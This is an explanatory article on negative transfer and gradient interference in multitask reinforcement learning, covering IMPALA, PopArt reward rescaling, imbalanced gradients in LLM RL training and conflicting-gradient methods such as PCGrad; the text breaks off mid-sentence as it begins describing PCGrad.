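# Negative transfer and gradient interference in multitask reinforcement learning

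## Training one network on many tasks

Multitask reinforcement learning trains one neural network on several tasks in parallel, using a numerical reward to guide changes to the network. The tasks might be 57 video games, or 50 chores for a simulated robot arm. The network sometimes ends up worse at a task than one trained only on that task, which researchers call negative transfer. This bears on whether training on many tasks produces one general ability to pursue goals (unified competence) or many separate skills stored in the same weights (a federation of skills).

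Whether a network trained on many tasks learns a general ability to pursue goals or a collection of separate skills matters to people who argue about AI risk. One worry is that a system with the general ability could use it to pursue a goal nobody intended, in a setting where it never trained. Separate skills would give less reason for that worry, though a system could still do harm with them.

### Policy, reward and value

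At each step, an agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a new observation and a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions. Here, a neural network computes the policy, so the policy depends on the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers.

The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over time. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this total, the return, as

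Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so quick success pays slightly better than slow success. The value function gives the return that the agent can expect, on average, from a given situation if it keeps to its policy.

Many agents have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which selects actions, and the critic estimates the value function for that policy (*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, 2020). Both improve by gradient steps. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which some measure of performance rises as that weight increases slightly. A gradient step adds a small multiple of this list to the weights.

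For the actor, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, write the direction of the step as

(G − v(S)) ∇ log π(A|S).

The first factor is the gap, G − v(S), between the return and the value the critic predicted for situation S. The second is the direction in weight space that makes action A more probable in that situation. If the critic predicted 4, a return of 6 gives a gap of +2 and the step makes the action more likely, while a return of 1 gives a gap of −3 and the step makes it less likely. Training also adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the square of the gap.

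Training on many tasks works the same way, except that all of them affect the same weights. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) assigns a fixed number of data-collecting programs to each task and sends all the experience to a central learner, which updates one network from mixed batches. A step that improves play in one game therefore also changes the network that plays the other games, and may improve or worsen play in them.

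A task here is a whole environment with its own dynamics and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this from a new goal inside the same environment. Some agents receive a task identifier, an input that specifies the current task. The IMPALA agent receives none and has to infer the task from its observations. Hessel and colleagues use the identifier for the critic during training but never give it to the policy.

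### Reward and imitation

A reward measures how good the agent's action was but doesn't indicate which action would have been best. So the agent has to try different actions, and its current policy determines the data it learns from next.

In imitation learning, a network learns from recorded behaviour, such as a skilled player's moves, without trial and error. Training raises the probability of the recorded action in each recorded situation. The update doesn't need a reward, and the data stay the same however badly the network performs. Distillation is a special kind of imitation in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of others that have already finished training. Offline reinforcement learning also uses recordings, but these include rewards, so training can favour the behaviour that earned more. *DaCe-DT* (2026) works in that setting, with recordings from several tasks mixed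 together.

If a network learns 50 tasks well by imitation, this shows that one set of weights can hold 50 behaviours, but not that training by reward on the same tasks would have found them.

### Measuring negative transfer

Transfer on a task is the multitask network's score minus the score of a single-task expert, a network trained only on that task. Transfer is negative when the multitask network scores lower than the expert. The main difficulty in measuring transfer is choosing which expert to compare against.

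Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace the study of negative transfer in machine learning to experiments by Rosenstein and colleagues in 2005, but an exact definition came much later. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed one for classifiers that borrow data from a source task to help with a target task. They take an algorithm's error when it is trained on both sets of data and subtract its error when it is trained on the target data alone, so a positive difference means negative transfer. They require the same algorithm in both runs because a comparison with the best possible method for the target task would attribute to the borrowed data a gap that might come from the difference between methods.

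Wang and colleagues also say that whether transfer helps or hurts depends partly on how much labelled data the learner has for the target task. A learner with none does little better than chance on its own, so data from another task can hardly hurt it. If it already has plenty, adding data from even a slightly different task can make it perform worse. A claim of negative transfer therefore means little unless the amount of labelled target data is reported.

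Some invented numbers make this concrete. One network trains on ten games with 100 million frames in total, 10 million from each game. Its designers try 20 combinations of training settings and keep the best, and the network scores 60 on game A. Here are three experts for game A:

| What the expert gets | Expert's score | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal data per task: 10 million frames, one combination of settings | 50 | +10 |
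| Equal total data: 100 million frames, one combination of settings | 75 | −15 |
| Equal data per task and equal tuning: 10 million frames, 20 combinations of settings | 64 | −4 |

Joint training looks helpful when the multitask network is compared with one expert and harmful when the same network is compared with the other two. Holding the data per task equal shows whether the other nine games added anything. For someone who has a fixed budget and cares only about game A, the total data should be equal instead. Both comparisons also require equal tuning, which is the easiest condition to miss.

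In the Atari comparison by Espeholt and colleagues, the joint agent and the experts had the same amount of data per task. Each expert trained on 200 million frames of its own game, and the joint agent trained on 200 million frames of each of the 57 games, 11.4 billion in all. The experts used one fixed set of hyperparameters (settings such as the size of the gradient step), while the joint agent used population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent, 24 in this case, and adapts their hyperparameters during training. This gave the joint agent an advantage in tuning, so if it still falls short of the experts, unequal tuning is unlikely to be the reason.

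Supervised learning, where the network trains on correct answers, shows more clearly how much tuning can matter. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, each ten times the last, on a translation model. The results varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those three rates as they did when a fixed setting was rerun with new random seeds. Researchers can therefore average over many seeds, report narrow error bars and still mistake the effect of a badly tuned baseline for an effect of the method. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that, with standard regularisation and stabilisation, plain training on the sum of the task losses matched or beat more complex multitask methods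 in reinforcement learning too, which gives reason to expect the same problem there.

Researchers also differ over what to measure. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports both the average reward during training and the level the agent finally reaches. These can diverge, since an agent can learn quickly at first but finish at a low level. When agents moved from the game Bomberman to the game Boulderchase, three of the methods did worse on both measures than a network without transfer. Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much experience an agent needs for each task. They prove, under certain assumptions, that their algorithm avoids negative transfer in the sense that the experience it needs in the worst case is comparable to what the single-task algorithm needs. This guarantee concerns how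 much experience an agent needs to learn, rather than its final score.

Averages across tasks can also mislead, because positive and negative transfer can occur in the same experiment. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) compares ways of assigning five prediction tasks to networks, using equal computing power. With enough computing power for five networks, the best arrangement used networks trained on three tasks each to handle three of the tasks, and networks trained on a single task to handle the other two.

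*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports a similar mix of gains and losses within a single test of language models. On 30 competition mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each, a model trained by reinforcement learning on several domains did better than a mathematics-only model on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. The multi-domain model had the higher average but did markedly worse on some problems. Some of the small differences may be due to chance, since 64 attempts leave an uncertainty of several percentage points on each problem.

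### Test suites and scores

DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in one simulated 3D world, which the agent sees through a first-person camera. The tasks involve navigation, memory, planning, laser tag and simple language, but all follow the same physical rules.

Atari-57 consists of 57 classic Atari 2600 games, most of which have little in common in appearance, rules or rewards.

Meta-World contains 50 tasks for a single simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Its multitask versions are MT10, which uses 10 of the tasks, and MT50, which uses all 50. The agent receives a task identifier, and its score is the mean success rate.

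Published Meta-World results are not always comparable, because they may use different reward functions. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that new reward functions had at some point overwritten the original ones, and that papers kept comparing results across the two versions. In their own runs on MT10, PaCo, which combines shared and task-specific weights, scored 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones, a gap that could be larger than the difference between the methods being compared.

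Success rates are already on a common scale, but game points are not, so researchers who use Atari-57 and DMLab-30 convert each raw score to a human-normalised score:

100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Human-normalized scores put random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%. On one DMLab-30 maze task, Espeholt and colleagues report 54.0 points for the human, 4.1 for random play and 31.1 for their multitask agent, so the agent's normalized score is (31.1 − 4.1) / (54.0 − 4.1), or 54%.

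The method used to combine task scores into one figure can greatly change how well an agent appears to perform. On Atari-57, the multitask agent of Espeholt and colleagues has a mean human-normalised score of 176.9% and a median of 59.7%. Very high scores on some games raise the mean. The median is the 29th of the 57 scores in order, so the agent is below 60% of the human level on about half of the games. But the median would stay the same even if the scores on all 28 games below it fell to zero.

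For DMLab-30, Espeholt and colleagues use a capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100% before averaging. The cap stops an agent from making up for failures with a few superhuman results, but it can also hide positive transfer. On one task, which involves answering questions about quantities, the single-task expert reaches 119% of the human level and the multitask agent reaches 143%. Both count as 100%, so the multitask agent's gain doesn't raise the average.

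### Four candidate causes

Researchers often explain negative transfer as competition between tasks, and the phrase covers several mechanisms. Xin and colleagues write of tasks that compete for model capacity. Hessel and colleagues write of competition for the limited resources of one learning system, though their own remedy acts on the scale of the returns. *DaCe-DT* uses negative transfer and gradient interference as other names for conflicting gradients. But negative transfer is an outcome, a lower score, and at least four different things could bring it about:

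- Reward-scale imbalance: one task has much larger returns than the others and so dominates the shared update.
- Gradient conflict: the step that improves one task points against the step that improves another, so progress on the first undoes progress on the second.
- Interference through the agent's own experience: the policy also collects the data, so what the agent has learned on one task can change what it tries, and therefore what it can learn, on another.
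- Lack of network capacity: the network is too small to represent good behaviour on all the tasks at once, however well the training goes.

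## Unequal reward scales: IMPALA and PopArt

Two papers from 2018 show how much unequal reward scales can matter. Espeholt and colleagues compared one multitask IMPALA network with single-task experts. The network scored slightly higher than the experts on DMLab-30 but far lower on Atari-57. Hessel and colleagues then kept the same agent but changed how it scales its returns, which nearly doubled its median Atari score.

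### One network on DMLab-30

IMPALA separates playing from learning. Each data-collecting program copies the learner's latest policy, plays 100 steps with it and sends back a record of what the agent saw, what it did, what reward it got and the probability the policy gave each action. (Espeholt and colleagues call these programs actors, in a different sense from the actor in an actor-critic agent.) By the time a record arrives, the learner's policy has usually changed slightly. The learner corrects for this by giving less weight to actions that its current policy is less likely to take than the copy was.

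For DMLab-30, Espeholt and colleagues divided 150 of these programs among the 30 tasks. One learner trained one network, which had 15 convolutional layers (layers that pick out local patterns in an image) and only 1.6 million weights. They also trained a separate expert with the same design for each task.

| Agent | Mean capped score on DMLab-30 |
|---|---|
| 30 single-task experts | 44.5% |
| One multitask network | 46.5% |
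| One multitask network with population-based training | 49.4% |

So on average joint training helped, and Espeholt and colleagues report this as positive transfer.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the experts. Espeholt and colleagues tried 24 combinations of hyperparameters but chose one combination for all 30 experts, when some tasks would probably have done better with another. The plain multitask network had the same restriction and search ranges, so the fair comparison is its 46.5% against the experts' 44.5%. The other 2.9 points came with population-based training, which the experts didn't have. Each figure is the best result from its search, with no repeat runs, so a two-point lead could be luck. The data budgets look even, since the learning curves are plotted against frames summed over all the environments, and on that measure the tuned multitask network leads the experts throughout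 training.

The scores on individual tasks are more informative than the average. Espeholt and colleagues list them for the experts and for the 49.4% agent, which did better than the experts on 19 tasks, worse on 8 and equally well on 3. The table below groups the tasks by the first word of their names and averages the normalised scores, capped at 100%.

| Group | Tasks | Experts | Multitask | Better / worse / same |
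|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language instructions | 4 | 58% | 82% | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| Exploration | 8 | 56% | 72% | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Sky mazes | 2 | 25% | 38% | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| Laser tag | 4 | 15% | 19% | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Psychology tests | 4 | 20% | 19% | 0 / 1 / 3 |
| Rooms | 5 | 41% | 39% | 2 / 3 / 0 |
| Natural terrain | 3 | 86% | 50% | 0 / 3 / 0 |

Joint training clearly hurt performance on natural terrain. On the task with a large fixed map, the expert reached 94% of the human level, while the multitask network reached 29%. An agent can do better on a fixed map by memorizing it, which may be hard while the same weights are learning 29 other tasks, but nobody tested that explanation.

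The effect was different in laser tag, where three of the four experts scored no better than random play, or hardly better. The only expert that learned to play had trained in a small arena with three opponents, where a beginner is most likely to hit somebody by accident. The multitask network practised in all four arenas and made some progress in each. It may have learned to aim where hits were frequent and then used that skill where they were rare.

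The positive transfer on DMLab-30 is consistent with a network that shares vision, movement and some ability to interpret instructions across tasks. Such a network could have one general mechanism for pursuing goals, or a separate mechanism for each task that relies on the same vision. The transfer therefore does little to show whether the network has a single general competence or a collection of separate skills.

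### The same agent on Atari-57

On Atari, the experts used the same deep architecture as the multitask network but had a mean human-normalised score of 957.6%, against its 176.9%.

The experts' median was 191.8%, against 59.7% for the multitask network. The experts' figure comes from Kung-Fu Master, the middle game when all 57 are put in order of the experts' normalised scores. The expert scored 43,375.5 points there. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference scores for that game as 258.5 for random play and 22,736.3 for a human, which gives

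(43,375.5 − 258.5) / (22,736.3 − 258.5) = 191.8%.

The multitask network did almost as well on that game, with 41,905 points, but it was far behind in most others. In Space Invaders, for example, it scored 200 points and the expert scored 43,596. Across the 57 games, the expert scored higher on 48, the multitask network scored higher on 8, and both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

The multitask network performs much worse than experts trained with the same algorithm and network. Espeholt and colleagues describe it as competitive with a standard expert baseline, but that baseline used an older algorithm, A3C, and a smaller network. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, because it favored the multitask network. The experts used fixed hyperparameters that came from tuning A3C on six games. The experts did have one advantage, which was that each chose only among the actions that do something in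 its game, while the multitask network had to choose among all 18 Atari actions in every game.

The multitask network outscored the experts in a few games. In Enduro and Freeway, the experts scored zero, while the multitask network scored 971 and 21.4 respectively. A human scores 29.6 in Freeway. An expert that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from, whereas training on other games may have given the multitask network behaviors that happened to earn a first reward in these two.

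The games differ in appearance, rules, and how many points they award. The difference in points is much easier to correct than the other two.

### Why large returns dominate the update

The steps that change the actor and the critic both contain the gap between the return G and the critic's prediction v(S):

actor: (G − v(S)) ∇ log π(A|S)

critic: (G − v(S)) ∇v(S)

Multiplying every reward in one game by 100 doesn't change the best way to play it. But it makes every return 100 times as large, and once the critic has adjusted, its predictions and the gap between them and the returns are 100 times as large too. The actor's step multiplies this gap by ∇ log π, which doesn't contain the reward, so the whole step also grows by a factor of 100.

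The critic's step can grow even faster. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that a critic needs larger weights in its last layer to predict larger returns. The gradient for the lower layers scales with both those weights and the gap between predicted and actual returns, so it grows with the square of the returns. With rewards 100 times as large, the updates to the lower layers become 10,000 times as large.

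In single-task training, a smaller step size can compensate for large rewards, but in multitask training all the games share one step size. In Pong, each point is worth +1 or −1, while in Ms. Pac-Man, eating one ghost can bring 1,600 points. With a step size small enough to keep learning stable in Ms. Pac-Man, the network hardly learns from Pong, and with one large enough for Pong, the updates from Ms. Pac-Man can destabilise the network. The cause is the difference in the size of the two gradients, so the problem can occur even when they don't point in opposite directions. Optimisers such as RMSProp, which both IMPALA and PopArt use, adjust the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient. But they use the combined gradient of all the tasks, so the task with the largest returns still dominates.

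Designers of Atari agents had long dealt with differences in score by clipping rewards to the range −1 to 1. Clipping has two drawbacks.

Clipping changes the agent's objective. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man becomes worth no more than a single dot, so the agent learns to seek frequent rewards rather than large ones. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this works well in many Atari games because their designs happen to suit it. Clipping can teach the wrong strategy when a game offers a choice between a small reward now and a large one later.

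Clipping also limits only individual rewards, while the update depends on the return, which adds up many of them. Take two games in which every reward is exactly 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent earns a reward at every step, the return is 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. If it earns one every hundred steps on average, the return averages about 1. The ratio between the two returns also changes as the agent improves, since a better player earns rewards more often. According to Hessel and colleagues, the size of a task's updates depends on how large its rewards are, how often they come, and how good the agent already is.

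Van Hasselt and colleagues found that even with clipped rewards, the typical size of the gradient varied across Atari games by almost four orders of magnitude.

### How PopArt works

PopArt rescales the returns. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed it for single-task agents, and Hessel and colleagues extended it to multitask actor-critic agents. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets", and each half of the phrase describes one part of the method.

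The rescaling starts with a running average of each task's returns and another of their squares. After each new return G from a task, the agent updates that task's averages:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βG

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βG²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here μ estimates the mean of the returns and σ their standard deviation. Hessel and colleagues set β to 0.0003, so each new return shifts the averages only slightly and older returns gradually lose their influence.

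The critic then learns to predict returns on a standard scale. For each task it has a separate output n(S), which the agent converts back into ordinary points:

v(S) = σ n(S) + μ, where n(S) = w·f(S) + b

The features f(S) come from the rest of the network, and w and b are the weights and the bias of the critic's last layer for that task. The two steps become:

actor: ((G − μ)/σ − n(S)) ∇ log π(A|S)

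critic: ((G − μ)/σ − n(S)) ∇n(S)

Since v(S) = σ n(S) + μ, the expression in the outer brackets equals (G − v(S))/σ, the old gap divided by the spread of returns on that task. If all the rewards in a game become 100 times as large, both the gap and σ do too, so the step stays the same size. The critic's last-layer weights don't have to grow either, because n(S) stays on the standard scale.

Each task needs its own μ and σ. If all tasks shared them, the agent would divide every return by the same number, and the ratio between the scales of returns in Ms. Pac-Man and Pong would not change.

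The other part of the method solves a problem that this rescaling creates. Whenever μ and σ change, the formula v(S) = σ n(S) + μ gives a new prediction for every situation in the task, including situations where the old one was right. PopArt cancels this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

The marks indicate the new values. Suppose a critic has one feature equal to 3, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, and that σ rises from 10 to 20 and μ from 0 to 5.

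| | Before | After, without the correction | After, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bias b | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Normalised output n = 3w + b | 6 | 6 | 2.75 |
| Prediction v = σn + μ | 10 × 6 + 0 = 60 | 20 × 6 + 5 = 125 | 20 × 2.75 + 5 = 60 |

The correction keeps the prediction at 60. If the agent then receives a return of 80, the gap is 20 points, which is 1 on the new scale but would have been 2 on the old one. The agent takes a step half as large because its estimate of how much returns vary on this task has doubled.

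van Hasselt and colleagues update the averages before each gradient step, so that a sudden huge return is already scaled down when the network learns from it. They prove that with β at 0.0001 a normalised return always lies between −100 and 100, whatever rewards the task turns out to contain. Hessel and colleagues take the gradient step first and then update the averages, and found that this worked well enough.

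Nobody could have set the agent's learned averages by hand, because they varied so widely. With unclipped rewards, the mean return rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never went above 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, it changed by several orders of magnitude during training.

### What PopArt changed

Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA with and without PopArt, using population-based training for both, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the differences. The Atari figures below are medians and the DMLab-30 figures are capped means.

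| Test | IMPALA | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-57, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari-57, clipped rewards, human starts | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Atari-57, unclipped rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Atari-57, unclipped rewards, human starts | 1.0% | 93.7% |
| DMLab-30, training tasks | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DMLab-30, test tasks | 58.4% | 72.8% |

With human starts, each episode begins partway through a game that a person was playing, so the agent can't rely on a memorised opening.

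Without clipping, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half of the games, while the version with PopArt did about as well as it had with clipping. (The 107.0% comes from Hessel and colleagues' results table; their text gives 101% for the same test, which would not change the conclusion.) The gain with clipped rewards matters more for explaining the imbalance between games, because clipping had already removed the differences in the size of individual rewards, yet PopArt still raised the median by 51 points. Much of the imbalance must therefore have come from how often rewards arrive and how well the agent plays.

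PopArt also gives the critic a separate output for each task, which adds weights and gives it information about which game is being played. Because either of these could have helped by itself, Hessel and colleagues trained a version with separate outputs but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, with and without clipping, so the improvement came from the rescaling.

PopArt raised IMPALA's Atari score to 110.7% without adding weights to the policy or giving it a task identifier. Much of plain IMPALA's poor performance therefore came from how training weighted the games, and isn't evidence that the games need separate mechanisms. The higher score also doesn't show that one mechanism plays all the games, because a network that stored 57 separate strategies could reach it too.

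On DMLab-30, part of the improvement since the first paper came from giving the agent more actions. Hessel and colleagues noticed that some tasks were impossible with the original agent's nine actions. It couldn't look up or down, which a few of the psychology tests require, and it turned in steps too coarse for good aim in laser tag. With 15 actions, the baseline reached 58.4%, compared with 49.4% in the first paper. PopArt added 14.4 points and outperformed the baseline in all three repeats of the experiment. It had smaller differences in reward scale to correct than on Atari, because all the DMLab-30 agents already passed their rewards through a function that keeps them between −0.3 and 5.

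The difference between the score of 72.8% and the experts' 44.5% may not all be positive transfer, because the experts had only nine actions. Without experts that had the larger action set, we can't tell how much of it is.

### The gap that remains on Atari

On Atari, the deep experts had a median score of 191.8%, compared with 59.7% for plain multitask training and 110.7% for PopArt. PopArt therefore closed about 39% of the gap between plain multitask training and the experts.

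That percentage is rough, because the median can fall on different games for different agents. The comparison is also biased in both directions. Each expert chose from a smaller set of actions, which made its task easier, but the experts had fixed hyperparameters and no PopArt, and better experts would have left a larger gap. Hessel and colleagues mention that their agent beat 57 separately trained DQN agents (an older type of Atari agent) with the same total number of frames. That result shows practical progress but doesn't measure transfer, because the agents used different algorithms.

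PopArt might well have helped the experts, since a badly matched reward scale can ruin training even with only one task. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests this on Catch, a very simple game, with 12 runs for each setting. With ordinary rewards, an actor-critic agent scored 0.993 without PopArt and 0.975 with it. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, it scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. With all rewards divided by 1,000, both versions failed. The equations above don't predict that last failure, which may come from a detail of the agent's implementation.

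The Catch result suggests that an Atari task suffers when its returns are badly matched to the step size, whether or not other tasks are present. Multitask training makes a mismatch almost unavoidable, because no single step size can suit 57 different scales. PopArt works by bringing all the tasks to a scale that suits one step size.

Most later Atari agents, including the one in *Agent57* (2020), instead compress returns with a function that shrinks large values far more than small ones. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this approach and cites a comparison in which it did significantly better than PopArt. But these agents learn one game at a time, and compression alone would not balance several tasks. A square root, for example, turns returns of 10,000 and 1 into 100 and 1, which helps a single network cope with both but still gives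 one task 100 times the weight of the other.

The remaining 81 points could come from gradients that point in opposite directions, the way the agent gathers experience, or a network that is too small. Some unequal scaling may also remain, because PopArt standardises only the first factor in the actor's step, the gap, and not the second, ∇ log π. If ∇ log π is larger in one game than in another, the updates will still be unequal. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that PopArt cut the spread of gradient sizes from almost four orders of magnitude to less than two, so one game's gradient could still be dozens of times the size of another's.

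### Unequal gradients in language models

Language models provide a clearer test of whether gradients stay unequal when rewards share a scale. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion.

They used two sets of tasks. One covered several domains:

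- Code, which consists of problems in the style of programming contests.
- Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target.
- MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems.
- FinQA, which has questions about financial tables and text.

The other set stayed within mathematics and combined MATH with DeepScaleR, which is harder, and Arithmetic, which is much easier.

Every task used the same rewards: 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, also normalises these rewards. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. The result, called the advantage, serves the same role as the gap G − v(S). Wu and colleagues also drew questions from each task with equal probability, so no task dominated because it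 had more data.

The gradients were still very unequal. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the gradient for Code was up to 15 times that for MATH. In the mathematics set, the squared length for Arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other tasks. The lengths themselves differed by factors of up to about 3.9 and 5.7, so Arithmetic trained as if its learning rate were up to 5.7 times that of the other tasks. The other two models showed the same pattern.

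Noise in a batch's gradient increases the gradient's squared length, even when the noise itself averages to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half, computed a gradient from each half and took the inner product of the two. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average it adds nothing to the inner product. To save computation, they measured only the last attention block, one of the repeated units that make up the model. In the smaller Qwen model, they also checked the first and middle blocks and found the same ordering of tasks.

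A larger gradient would be reasonable for a task that had more to gain. To test whether this explained the differences, Wu and colleagues measured how fast the reward rose on each task. Code had the largest gradients in the first set but some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic improved early, but in the second half of training it still had the largest gradients in its set despite having the smallest gains.

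They also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger. This lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 3.7 points in five of the six combinations of model and task set, and raised it by 0.9 points in the sixth. If gradient size indicated room for improvement, the average should have risen.

None of the obvious statistics explained why gradient sizes differed between tasks. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but not between tasks. FinQA had much larger gradients than MATH at the same size of advantage. Neither average reward nor length was consistently related to gradient size across tasks. FinQA had the longest prompts and large gradients, but Arithmetic had the shortest prompts and the largest gradients in its set.

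Wu and colleagues suggest a mathematical reason. For a function f that training tries to minimise, and under certain assumptions about its shape, the squared gradient stays within fixed multiples of the distance left to the minimum:

2m ≤ ‖∇f‖² / (f − f_min) ≤ 2L

The constants m and L describe how sharply the function curves. Within one task they stay the same, so a large gradient does suggest there is a lot left to learn. Another task can have different constants, and then the same gradient may correspond to a much smaller possible improvement. This explains how the mismatch is possible, but Wu and colleagues say they don't know why Code or Arithmetic has the larger gradients.

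In these models, putting rewards on a common scale did not make the updates equal, so a method like PopArt would probably not be enough. It's less clear how much harm the imbalance did. Wu and colleagues tried giving the large-gradient tasks more weight, but not less. They also trained no single-task experts, so their results don't show whether any task suffered negative transfer.

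## Conflicting gradients on shared weights

Even when two tasks' updates are the same size, they can push the same weights in opposite directions. Researchers have designed several ways of combining gradients to prevent this, and early results on simulated robot tasks looked very good. Later experiments suggest that much of the improvement came from evening out gradient sizes.

### What one task's step does to another

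Let Jⱼ(θ) be the average return on task j when the network has weights θ, and let gⱼ be its gradient. If the weights change by a small amount Δ, the return changes by approximately

Jⱼ(θ + Δ) − Jⱼ(θ) ≈ gⱼ · Δ

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A step along task i's gradient with step size α is Δ = αgᵢ, so

change in Jⱼ ≈ α gᵢ · gⱼ

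If the inner product is positive, practice on task i also improves task j. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and practice on task i makes task j worse. To first order the effect is the same in both directions, because gᵢ · gⱼ equals gⱼ · gᵢ. (Most papers minimise a loss instead of maximising a return, which flips the signs of the gradients but not the sign of their inner product.)

The inner product depends on both the lengths of the gradients and the angle φ between them:

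gᵢ · gⱼ = ‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖ cos φ

Multiplying one task's gradient by a positive constant, which is roughly what PopArt does, changes how much damage a conflict causes but can't remove the conflict.

Joint training follows the sum of the gradients. With two tasks, the change in task 1 is approximately

α (‖g₁‖² + g₁ · g₂)

The first term is task 1's gain from its own gradient, and the second is the effect of task 2's gradient. Their sum is negative only if ‖g₂‖ cos φ < −‖g₁‖, so the gradients must conflict and task 2's must be longer than task 1's. If the gradients have equal length, a small joint step harms neither task, whatever the angle between them.

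A simple count of conflicts is hard to interpret because researchers estimate gradients from small batches of experience, which makes the estimates noisy. If two tasks are unrelated, the inner products of their measured gradients will fall on both sides of zero, so about half of the gradient pairs will conflict even though neither task does the other much harm.

### Passing conflicts and lasting trade-offs

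Two tasks can conflict at one point in training even if some setting of the weights is optimal for both. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y. Task 1's score is −½x², which is highest when x = 0. Task 2's score is −½(x + y)², which is highest when x + y = 0. At x = 1 and y = −3, the gradients are (−1, 0) and (2, 2), with an inner product of −2. Following the first gradient lowers x, while following the second raises it. But x = 0 and y = 0 maximizes both scores, and small steps along the plain sum of the gradients lead there.

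Suppose there is only one weight, x, and task 1 is best at x = 0 while task 2 is best at x = 1. Every point between 0 and 1 is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change improves one task without harming another. A point is Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the task gradients is zero, so that no small step improves every task to first order.

A negative inner product between two tasks' gradients during training is consistent with either a lasting trade-off between their policies or a passing conflict. In Meta-World, the agent receives a task identifier, so a large enough network could behave differently in every task, and a lasting trade-off would have to come from limited capacity. A passing conflict comes from the route that training takes, and a better way of combining gradients might fix it.

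### Three conditions for harm

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict does little damage by itself, since the average of the gradients is still the right direction for improving average performance. They expect serious harm when three conditions hold together:

- The gradients conflict, so that cos φ is negative.
- One gradient is much longer than the other and dominates the sum.
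- The objective is highly curved, so that the gradient changes quickly as the weights move.

Curvature matters because the first-order formula assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the step. Suppose a network has one weight, x, which starts at 1. Task 1 has the score −50x² and task 2 has the score x, so their gradients are −100 and 1. With a step size of 0.02, following the summed gradient moves x by −1.98, to −0.98. The first-order formula predicts a gain of 198 for task 1, but the step crosses the peak at x = 0 and ends almost as far away on the other side, so task 1 gains only 1.98. Task 2 loses 1.98, which cancels the gain. Repeated steps like this can move the weight back and forth across the peak without making progress.

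With a quarter of the step size, task 1 would gain about 37 and task 2 would lose about 0.5. The harm therefore also depends on the step size.

To measure the difference in length, Yu and colleagues use

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

which is 1 when the lengths are equal and about 0.2 when one gradient is ten times as long as the other. They prove that one step of their method leaves a lower total loss than one plain step if cos φ ≤ −Φ, the curvature is high enough and the step size is large enough. For gradients of equal length, this requires exactly opposite directions. When one is ten times as long, any angle above about 101 degrees is enough. The theorem gives both methods the same step size, so it leaves open whether the plain sum would do as well with a smaller one.

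They also looked for these conditions in a small test with two Meta-World tasks, reaching and pressing a button. Over the first 100 training iterations, the curvature stayed positive and rose. When the gradients conflicted, the condition on angle and length usually held until the network trained with their method began to learn the button task, after which it held less often. This fits their account, but learning the task may have reduced the conflict, rather than reduced conflict allowing the network to learn.

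### How PCGrad works

The method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". At each update it works as follows:

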